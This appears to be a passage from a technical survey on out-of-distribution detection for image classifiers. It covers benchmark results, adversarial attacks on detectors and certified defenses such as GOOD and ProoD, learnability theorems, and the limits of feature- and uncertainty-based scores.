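| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% | 71.6% / 89.4% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 72.1% / 92.7% | 75.2% / 93.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 95.7% | 46.5% / 44.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 77.0% / 86.4% | 78.3% / 92.3% |
| BBAS | 90.7% / 94.5% | 78.6% / 95.1% | 83.0% / 93.0% |

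ASH varies the most, with the best far-OOD result in the table on one ImageNet-1K network and a result below chance on another. KNN beats the MSP on CIFAR-10 but is about five points worse on near-OOD images with both ImageNet-1K networks. BBAS is the most consistent detector in the table, though its developers chose which detectors to show. They left out SCALE because they had no Swin-T results for it, but on ResNet-50 it did better than BBAS, with 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD images.

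Near-OOD detection has improved much less than far-OOD detection. On ResNet-50, replacing the MSP with ASH raises the far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points, which closes about 70% of the gap to a perfect score. The near-OOD AUROC rises by only 2.2 points, which closes 9% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that earlier researchers designed their methods on far-OOD datasets. The contamination in SSB-hard is probably another reason, since it lowers the highest near-OOD score a good detector can reach.

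By these figures, near-OOD results have also changed little since 2023, when Zhang and colleagues' best result on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%. That result came from ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends altered versions of each training picture. The best near-OOD figure in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison is 83.0%, on a more accurate network, and InterNeg reached 82.2% with CLIP. None of these comparisons covers the whole field, so other recent detectors may score higher.

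Results are much worse in the full-spectrum tests, where the MSP lost about 15 points on near-OOD pictures. MOS, which first assigns a picture to a broad group of classes and then to a class within it, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best full-spectrum result, 69.7%, came from applying a score called SHE to a network trained with AugMix. SHE compares a picture's features with a stored pattern for its class.

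Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky paired artistic renderings of known classes with photographs of new classes from ImageNet-OOD. The MSP gave the rendering the higher in-distribution score in 48.0% of pairs, and ViM in only 35.9%. A system that used ViM to find new classes would therefore tend to flag a painting of a dog before a photograph of an unknown object.

### From test sets to future inputs

NINCO's thousands of images give a fairly precise estimate of a detector's error on the dataset's 64 classes, but the sample size for predicting how the detector will handle some other class is closer to 64. If a detector did well on all 64, and they were a random sample of the classes it might be given, its developers could be 95% confident that it would fail on at most 4.6% of all such classes, since $0.954^{64} \approx 0.05$.

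But Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes by hand to be varied and difficult, so the 4.6% does not apply to a deployed system, which may receive far easier or far stranger inputs.

An average can also hide a serious failure. A pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score had a good average on NINCO, yet it accepted every plain black, white and grey picture in a separate set of simple tests. A camera with a covered lens or a broken sensor could produce such pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class, and counting how many simple tests a detector fails instead of averaging the results. An improvement on most classes is also less likely to come from luck or from overfitting to a few long-used test sets.

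Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with the NINCO classes that overlap with that dataset than with the others. They found no substantial difference, which suggests that pretraining helps mainly by producing better features, more than by exposing the model to the test classes.

The rankings are most useful for choosing which detectors to try. Developers can then test these on their own classifier, using OOD inputs that might reach it. For a system that reads lung slides, those could be slides of healthy tissue, other organs and other stains, as well as blank or blurred scans. If developers use some of these to tune the detector, they should keep whole categories aside for the test, such as every slide from one organ. Otherwise, the test would again measure only how well the detector handles the kinds of OOD input used to tune it.

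## Inputs altered by an adversary to pass the test

Ordinary OOD test sets contain pictures that nobody has altered to fool the detector. An attacker can take a picture that the detector rejects and change its pixels slightly, so that its score rises above the threshold. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a picture of a mailbox. The altered picture still shows a mailbox, but the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it as a 70 speed-limit sign.

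An attacker can also alter an in-distribution (ID) picture to lower its score until the detector rejects it. This can flood reviewers with ordinary cases, though it doesn't let a wrong label through. Most defenses address only attacks that get unknown inputs accepted, partly because making a classifier resist altered ID pictures usually lowers its accuracy.

### The worst-case score

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst-case score of an OOD picture $x$ is the highest score among all valid pictures $x'$ within that limit:

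$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i} S(x')$$

An attack on $x$ can succeed only if $S_{\max}(x) \ge \gamma$. Common limits are 0.01, which is hardly visible, and 8/255, or about 0.031.

FPR95 is computed from $S(x)$ at the unaltered test pictures, and $S_{\max}(x)$ can be much higher. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 0.31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only 0.006. A detector that handles ordinary noise well can therefore still be easy to fool with small changes chosen to raise the score.

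Outlier Exposure trains only on unaltered outliers. In a test by Chen and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, it accepted 3.66% of unaltered out-of-distribution pictures and 99.94% of altered ones.

To get a worst-case FPR95 or AUROC, we replace the score of each OOD picture with its worst-case score and leave the ID scores alone. Nobody can compute $S_{\max}$ exactly for a large network, but it is possible to bound it from both sides. The highest score that an attack finds is a lower bound, because a stronger attack might find a higher one. A mathematical proof can provide an upper bound. For the five OOD pictures in the earlier example, invented values might be:

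| Original score | Highest score found | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Against the same ten ID pictures, the three columns give AUROCs of 0.68, 0.54 and 0.44. The true worst-case AUROC therefore lies between 0.44 and 0.54. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) calls the lower limit the guaranteed AUC and the upper limit the adversarial AUC. A detector without a proven bound has a guaranteed AUC of 0.

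### Training on altered outliers

Hein and colleagues proposed a defense called ACET together with their theorem on overconfident ReLU networks. It adds a term to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{outliers}}\left[\max_{|u_i - z_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i} \ \max_k \log f_k(u)\right]$$

Here $f_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$. For each outlier $z$, training searches for the nearby image $u$ on which the classifier is most confident, then lowers that confidence. ACET originally used smoothed noise and training images with shuffled pixels as outliers, and later versions used natural images.

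ATOM uses an extra class for outliers and trains the network to put altered outliers there. It also selects which outliers to train on, because most pictures in a large unlabeled pool are so easy to reject that they do little to move the boundary between known and unknown inputs. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM draws 400,000 pictures from the pool and sorts them by their probability of belonging to the outlier class, lowest first. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. The skipped pictures look the most like ID data, and some of them probably are ID data, since the pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

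The table gives the FPR95 that Chen and colleagues first reported, averaged over six OOD datasets. ID is the positive class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.54% | 100.00% | 78.05% | 100.00% |
| OE | 3.66% | 99.94% | 49.21% | 100.00% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 74.45% | 50.93% | 76.27% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 32.30% | 38.72% |

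ATOM's selection of outliers and its use of altered outliers in training both seemed necessary. On altered CIFAR-10 tests, FPR95 was about 24 points higher with randomly chosen outliers and about 79 points higher without altered outliers in training.

Most of the results reported for ATOM and ACET did not hold up when Meinke and colleagues attacked the published models again with a stronger search. The search allowed changes of only 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 the models had been trained to withstand. ATOM's AUROC against SVHN fell from 99.6% to 8.6% for the CIFAR-10 model and from 93.6% to 0.2% for the CIFAR-100 model. ACET's CIFAR-100 model failed in the same way. Only ACET's CIFAR-10 model resisted, keeping an AUROC of 87.6% against SVHN, but it classified just 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly.

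The first tests were misleading because these defenses train the classifier to give nearly constant confidence around outliers. An attack that follows the slope of the confidence finds almost no slope there and may stop early, even if a nearby input would get much higher confidence, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### From intervals to a bound on the score

Interval bound propagation avoids the search. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose input $i$ of a layer lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The largest possible value of output $j$, before the ReLU, is at most

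$$\sum_{i:\, W_{ji} > 0} W_{ji}\, u_i + \sum_{i:\, W_{ji} < 0} W_{ji}\, l_i + b_j$$

To compute an upper bound on each output of a linear layer, we use the upper end of an input's range where its weight is positive and the lower end where its weight is negative. Swapping the ends gives a lower bound. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so we can apply it to both bounds and pass the results to the next layer.

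As an example, take a tiny network with two pixels, both 0.5, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes two features and a final number $g$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad g = 1 - h_1 - 2h_2$$

Both features equal 1 for the original picture, so $g = -2$. Each feature ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so $g \le 1 - 0.8 - 1.6 = -1.4$. If the network estimates the probability that the picture is ID as $1/(1+e^{-g})$, that estimate is 0.12 for the original and at most 0.20 for any altered version.

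The true maximum of $g$ is −1.6, when both pixels are 0.4. The bound is looser because it uses the minimum of $h_1$, at (0.4, 0.6), and the minimum of $h_2$, at (0.4, 0.4), though no single picture reaches both. Each layer can add such slack, so the bounds for a deep network may become too wide to be useful unless training keeps them narrow.

### GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a classifier to keep them narrow around outliers. Their method, GOOD, uses intervals to find an upper bound $\bar{d}_{kl}$ on the difference between the logits of every pair of classes $k$ and $l$. The largest class probability is then at most

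$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\bar{d}_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, no class can have a probability above 0.155. If logits can differ by up to 5, the bound rises to 0.94, which guarantees very little. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with GOOD had a proven limit of 22.7% on its confidence for changes of up to 0.01.

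GOOD worked best when outliers looked very different from the known classes. With house numbers as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its guaranteed AUROC was 98.1% even for changes of 0.03, and its accuracy was 96.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, enforcing the bound on every outlier lowered the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 to 70.0%, compared with 92.4% for OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced it only on the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch and trained the model to give low confidence on the rest without a guarantee. This raised the ordinary AUROC to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed value from 54.2% to 42.3%.

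ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, separates the proof from the classifier. A small discriminator estimates $p(\text{ID} \mid x)$, and an ordinary classifier of any size estimates the class. ProoD then mixes the classifier's probabilities with an even split, as OE would in the ideal case, and gives the classifier's probabilities a weight of $p(\text{ID} \mid x)$. Even if an attack makes the classifier completely certain, the largest class probability cannot exceed

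$$\frac{K-1}{K} \max_{x'} p(\text{ID} \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

Only the discriminator needs an interval bound, and it has just five layers. If the discriminator were the tiny network above and the classifier had ten classes, the combined confidence could not exceed 0.28.

ProoD also prevents the overconfidence that ordinary ReLU networks show far from the training data. The last layer of its discriminator $g$ has only negative weights, and the features entering that layer are never negative. Far enough in nearly any direction, at least one feature keeps growing, so $g$ falls toward minus infinity and the class probabilities approach an even split.

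Meinke and colleagues retrained the older methods with OpenImages as outliers and tested them against changes of 0.01. The known classes come from CIFAR-10. Each detection cell gives the ordinary, adversarial and guaranteed AUROC.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 94.9% | 91.1% / 0.9% / 0% | 97.3% / 0.0% / 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 86.0% / 4.0% / 0% | 99.3% / 4.6% / 0% |
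| ATOM | 93.6% | 78.3% / 21.7% / 0% | 94.4% / 24.1% / 0% |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 76.7% / 57.1% / 47.1% | 90.8% / 76.8% / 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% / 46.8% / 46.1% | 98.3% / 54.1% / 53.3% |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy or ordinary detection performance, while GOOD loses more than seven points of accuracy, partly because it needs a shallower classifier. ATOM's loss of accuracy depended on the data. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it resisted attacks much better, but its accuracy was 68.3%, nine points below an ordinary classifier's.

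The guarantees are weaker than they may appear. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution pictures, ProoD accepted 9.1% of ordinary house numbers and 100% of altered ones. This is consistent with a worst-case AUROC of 54%, because an altered picture is accepted if it outscores just the lowest 5% of in-distribution pictures.

Part of the problem comes from a constant that ProoD adds to $g$ after training the discriminator. The constant protects ordinary detection by reducing how much the discriminator lowers the confidence on ID pictures. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 3. In the tiny example, adding 3 would raise the bound on $g$ from −1.4 to 1.6 and the bound on the combined confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

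### How current detectors hold up

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked several post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, both to make known inputs look unknown and to make unknown inputs look known. The table gives average AUROCs over the OpenOOD test sets. PRO looks for a small change to the input that lowers its score, and uses the lowered score. ROSS, their own method, scores 25 noisy copies of the picture and takes the median, adding a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. The table shows both methods used with fDBD, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes.

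| Detector | ID scores lowered, 4/255 | OOD scores raised, 4/255 | OOD scores raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 51.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

PRO helps more against attacks that lower ID scores than against attacks that raise scores, while ROSS does about equally well against both. However, the noise worsens detection on unaltered pictures. With GEN as the underlying score, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC under the strongest score-raising attack from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered the AUROC on unaltered pictures from 91.2% to 84.7%.

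The attacks in the table targeted the underlying score, not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks designed for ROSS, in a version with five noisy copies, and found them weaker. ATOM's history is a reason to wait for independent researchers to attack ROSS before relying on that result.

Training a classifier to classify altered ID images correctly does not solve the problem either. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example with two known classes and two regions of outliers to argue that a detector needs training on altered versions of both ID data and outliers.

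Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested a different threat on ImageNet-1K in *TriScore*. They altered ID pictures, by up to 4/255 in most attacks, to make the *classifier* mislabel them, then counted the altered pictures as OOD. Under the label-based definition, an altered picture of a dog is still ID, so this test fits the mistake-based definition better. TriScore combines the energy score with two measures of how easily the prediction changes. Its average AUROC was the highest of the 16 detectors on all four networks, but it was only 62.1% to 72.0%. The MSP ranged from 58.4% to 61.4%.

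None of these attackers took the detector into account. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who does, and that pictures altered to get past TriScore often got past the MSP and energy scores too.

### Guarantees at ImageNet scale

None of this work has certified OOD detection on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ProoD came closest with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet pictures into nine kinds of animal. Its accuracy was 97.3%, and its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. At the 95% threshold, it still accepted every altered picture.

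Certificates for class predictions exist at ImageNet scale. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) attributes this to randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. These certificates prove that the predicted class will not change, but every class is wrong for an OOD input, so an OOD detector needs a proof that the confidence stays low.

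Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use smoothing for that purpose. If $G(x)$ is the largest class probability after averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their proof implies

$$G(x') \le G(x) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert}{\sigma}$$

Smoothing works for any network architecture, whereas interval bounds become useless on large networks. But its certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and sampling can only estimate $G$. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image by smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs.

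The bound also depends on the overall length of the change, which grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 gives a length of about 0.55. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, the added term is 1.8, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change has a length of 3.9, and $\sigma$ would have to exceed 3 for the bound to fall below 1. That is three times the range of pixel values, and noise that strong would hide most of the picture.

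## What in-distribution training can and cannot teach a detector

A proof that altering a mailbox cannot raise its score much is useful only if the detector gives the unaltered mailbox a low score. Most detectors must do this without examples of OOD inputs, because their developers use only ID data to train the classifier and set the threshold. Whether ID data contain enough information for this is partly a mathematical question and partly a question about what classifiers learn.

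### One algorithm for every kind of OOD data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when an algorithm can learn the task from ID data alone. They start with a set of allowed domains, where each domain pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the algorithm can choose from. A rule $h$ either gives an input one of the $K$ classes or rejects it. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, the rule's risk is

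$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its average loss on ID inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its average loss on OOD inputs. The algorithm receives $n$ labeled ID inputs and picks a rule. OOD detection is learnable if, in every allowed domain, the expected risk of that rule is within $\epsilon(n)$ of the lowest risk in $\mathcal{H}$, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

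Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a linear condition. For every allowed domain and every $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1,

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha) \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here inf means the lowest value that the rules can reach or approach. The condition holds when a single rule can do about as well on ID inputs as the best rule for ID inputs, and about as well on OOD inputs as the best rule for OOD inputs. It is necessary because the algorithm can't learn $\alpha$ from ID training data, so it must pick the same rule whether OOD inputs are rare or common.

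The condition fails when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose "violin" is the only known class, and 20% of violin pictures are indistinguishable from 20% of viola pictures. Accepting these shared pictures gives a risk of $0.2\alpha$, and rejecting them gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$. If 10% of inputs are violas, accepting has the lower risk, 0.02 against 0.18. If 90% are violas, the risks swap and rejecting is better. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. OOD detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed, unless all the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ reject exactly the same inputs.

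Measuring success by AUROC removes the dependence on $\alpha$ but not the problem. Suppose half the ID pictures show violins and half show flutes. The OOD pictures are either all violas that look exactly like the violins or all recorders that look exactly like the flutes. A score that ranks everything violin-shaped lowest has an AUROC of 0.75 against violas and 0.25 against recorders. A score that ranks everything flute-shaped lowest has 0.25 against violas and 0.75 against recorders. Nothing in the ID pictures favors one score over the other, so no algorithm can guarantee an AUROC above 0.5.

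Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for ID and OOD distributions that never overlap. It applies when the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ (a measure of how flexible a set of rules is) is finite and the rules can accept infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension guarantees that learning succeeds in ordinary classification, but it is not enough here. For example, the set of rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one has a VC dimension of only 1. If every OOD input equals the excluded number, a sample of other numbers does not reveal which number that is.

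Learning succeeds under stronger assumptions:

- If the number of possible inputs is finite and ID and OOD inputs never overlap, a large enough network can learn the task. Digital pictures meet the finiteness requirement, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 pictures, so this guarantee has little practical value.
- If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, learning succeeds exactly when, for each of them, one rule is nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility.
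- If ID and OOD inputs are always at least a fixed distance apart, within a bounded space, nearest-neighbor detection approaches the best possible result as the training set grows. This is their formal version of far-OOD detection.

They leave near-OOD detection as an open question.

### How many examples are enough

Fang and colleagues require a single error bound $\epsilon(n)$ that holds for every allowed domain. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls this uniform learnability, because one sample size must be enough for all domains. It also defines non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm must eventually stop and return a good rule, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the domain and has no upper limit.

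Far-OOD detection can be learned from ID examples alone, but the number needed depends on the data. If no OOD input lies within a distance $\tau$ of any ID input, the algorithm can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. Its only errors are rejections of ID inputs that are more than $\tau$ from every training example. If the ID data form $m$ small, equally common clusters that are far apart, the expected share of ID inputs rejected after $n$ examples is $(1-1/m)^n$. Getting this below 5% takes 29 examples for 10 clusters and about 3,000 for 1,000 clusters. No fixed number of examples works for every $m$, so the problem is not uniformly learnable. But the algorithm can keep drawing ID examples, check how many fall outside the accepted region, and stop when few do.

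The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. In every row, ID and OOD inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| ID and OOD at least $\tau$ apart | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID or OOD density changes gradually | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
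| ID region is convex and ID data have a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

The distinction turns three negative results into positive ones: far-OOD detection in an unbounded space, detection with gradually changing densities in an unbounded space, and detection with a convex ID region and a density. The result for gradual densities also covers some near-OOD problems, because it doesn't require a gap between ID and OOD data. If the OOD density cannot rise suddenly, it must be very low close to an ID example.

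Convexity alone is not enough because most of the data may lie on the edge of the region. If 99% of ID inputs lie on a circle and 1% lie inside it, a polygon joining any finite number of examples contains at most 1% of the ID data.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the only assumption is that in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, however many examples it is given. If 1% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 0.99%, so in the worst case a detector hardly improves on the 1% risk of accepting everything. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors.

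These theorems are about the worst case among the allowed domains, and only an attacker would choose real OOD inputs to defeat the algorithm. The theorems show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about OOD data, such as a minimum distance from the ID data. A classifier's features may not preserve that distance, even for inputs that look quite different from the ID data to a person.

### Features that leave out the difference

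Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier solve a different problem from the one their developers care about. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and an output-based score measures the classifier's uncertainty about the class. Neither score is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached about 95% accuracy. But when the Mahalanobis score was used to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require the details that separate cats from dogs, so the network could learn its three classes without representing those details.

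A classifier with 1,000 classes has to represent many more details. To measure what is still missing, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet-1K networks and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID features from those of one OOD dataset at a time. The oracle had labeled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have, but it still made errors on held-out pictures for the harder datasets. They attribute these errors to features that are the same for ID and OOD pictures.

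They also measured how much a detector loses by using features that don't help with a given OOD dataset. For this, they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis score splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

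In an invented example, if the AUROC were 0.75 with the ordinary score, 0.87 with selected features and 0.92 with the oracle, the total error of 0.25 would consist of 0.08 that remains even with the oracle, 0.12 that selecting features removes, and 0.05 that only the oracle removes. In the experiments, selecting features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

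A developer needs OOD data to select the useful directions, and directions selected for one kind of OOD input may not suit another. The 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from ID data alone, but on the vision transformers they were at most negligibly better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

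Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate some of the same features. A detector can also use earlier layers or the picture itself. The error also depends on the test pictures. Known objects in the OOD set raise it, while an incidental difference in style can lower it, because the oracle can learn the style instead of the new classes.

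The gap between an oracle and a detector that uses only ID data does appear elsewhere. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. In 19 settings with documents, text and images, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels detected OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. When the unknown class was Mac hardware, a topic in a newsgroup collection, the classifier trained with OOD labels reached 0.882 and the other detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

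The same study shows that a poor result can come from a faulty test instead. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the "unknown" class, but the network had trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check for this mistake flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers difficult but not faulty. The mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on the usual benchmarks.

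### Uncertainty about the class

Output-based scores have the same problem as the features, because the logits are computed from those features. They also do a poor job of separating inputs that fit several known classes from inputs that fit none. Many ImageNet-1K pictures show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues tested how well several output-based scores from five networks separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. The pictures with several labels are clearly ID, but the networks' outputs were nearly as uncertain for them as for pictures of new classes.

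That result comes from a subset chosen for its ambiguity. It shows which familiar pictures a detector will wrongly reject, but not how well the detector does overall. On all ImageNet-1K test pictures, the MSP averaged 79.8% in the ImageNet-OOD paper's tests.

The opposite error occurs when a network is confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD data. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy scores, so on average these scores accepted most OOD pictures at the FPR95 threshold. The rates varied widely by network and dataset. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of pictures with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet pictures. On Textures, it accepted about 49%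 on average over the 14 networks.

Two of their other examples are less convincing. Output-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but many of those pictures show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet-1K class. The other example used a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI dataset, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so under the label-based definition a detector should accept about 95% of them.

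Li and colleagues combined the two types of score by adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized MSP. This improved detection for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. No combination of these scores can separate inputs that have the same features.

A score can still work well when it measures class uncertainty or distance rather than whether an input is OOD. A detector only has to rank inputs well, and these scores can do that if OOD inputs tend to be more uncertain or more distant. On the OpenOOD far-OOD test for ImageNet-1K, ASH reached an AUROC of 95.7% with a ResNet-50 trained only on the known classes. Li and colleagues show that such success is not guaranteed and identify cases where these scores fail. How often those cases occur depends on the application and cannot be determined from their argument.

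### Ensembles and disagreement

Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a blur that hides whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which model is right, so more data can reduce it. A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by training $M$ networks from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree:

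$$\text{disagreement}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

Here $p_m(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $m$, and $H$ is the entropy. A higher value means "more OOD". With two networks and two classes, the calculation might look like this:

| Picture | "Cat", network 1 | "Cat", network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
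|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The average probability of "cat" is 0.5 for both pictures, so the MSP of the ensemble cannot separate them, but disagreement among the networks can. This partly answers the objection about ambiguous pictures, but it works only if the networks disagree about the airplane. They may all have learned the same features and be confident in the same wrong label.

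Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty disappears as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one setting of the network's weights remains plausible, and it gives a definite prediction for every input, ID or OOD. The absence of epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot show that an input is ID. They tested this with an image classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

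A simple model shows why the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose a prediction is $w \cdot x$, where the unknown weight $w$ has a prior variance of 1. Each training example has $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and a noise variance of 1. After $n$ examples, the variance of $w$ is $1/(1+n)$, so the variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{x^2}{1+n}$$

With 99 examples, this is 0.01 for a familiar input and 1 for an unfamiliar one at $x = 10$. With 9,999 examples, the values are 0.0001 and 0.01. None of the examples is at $x = 10$, but they determine $w$, which determines the prediction at every $x$.

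However, the unfamiliar input is still 100 times as uncertain as the familiar one. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same until both values are too small to tell from zero. A threshold chosen with the smaller training set would now accept everything, but developers can recalibrate it. Shrinking uncertainty therefore does not by itself prove that detection gets worse. The loss in Li and colleagues' experiment may have occurred because the averaged class probabilities combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and only the aleatoric part remains when there is a lot of data.

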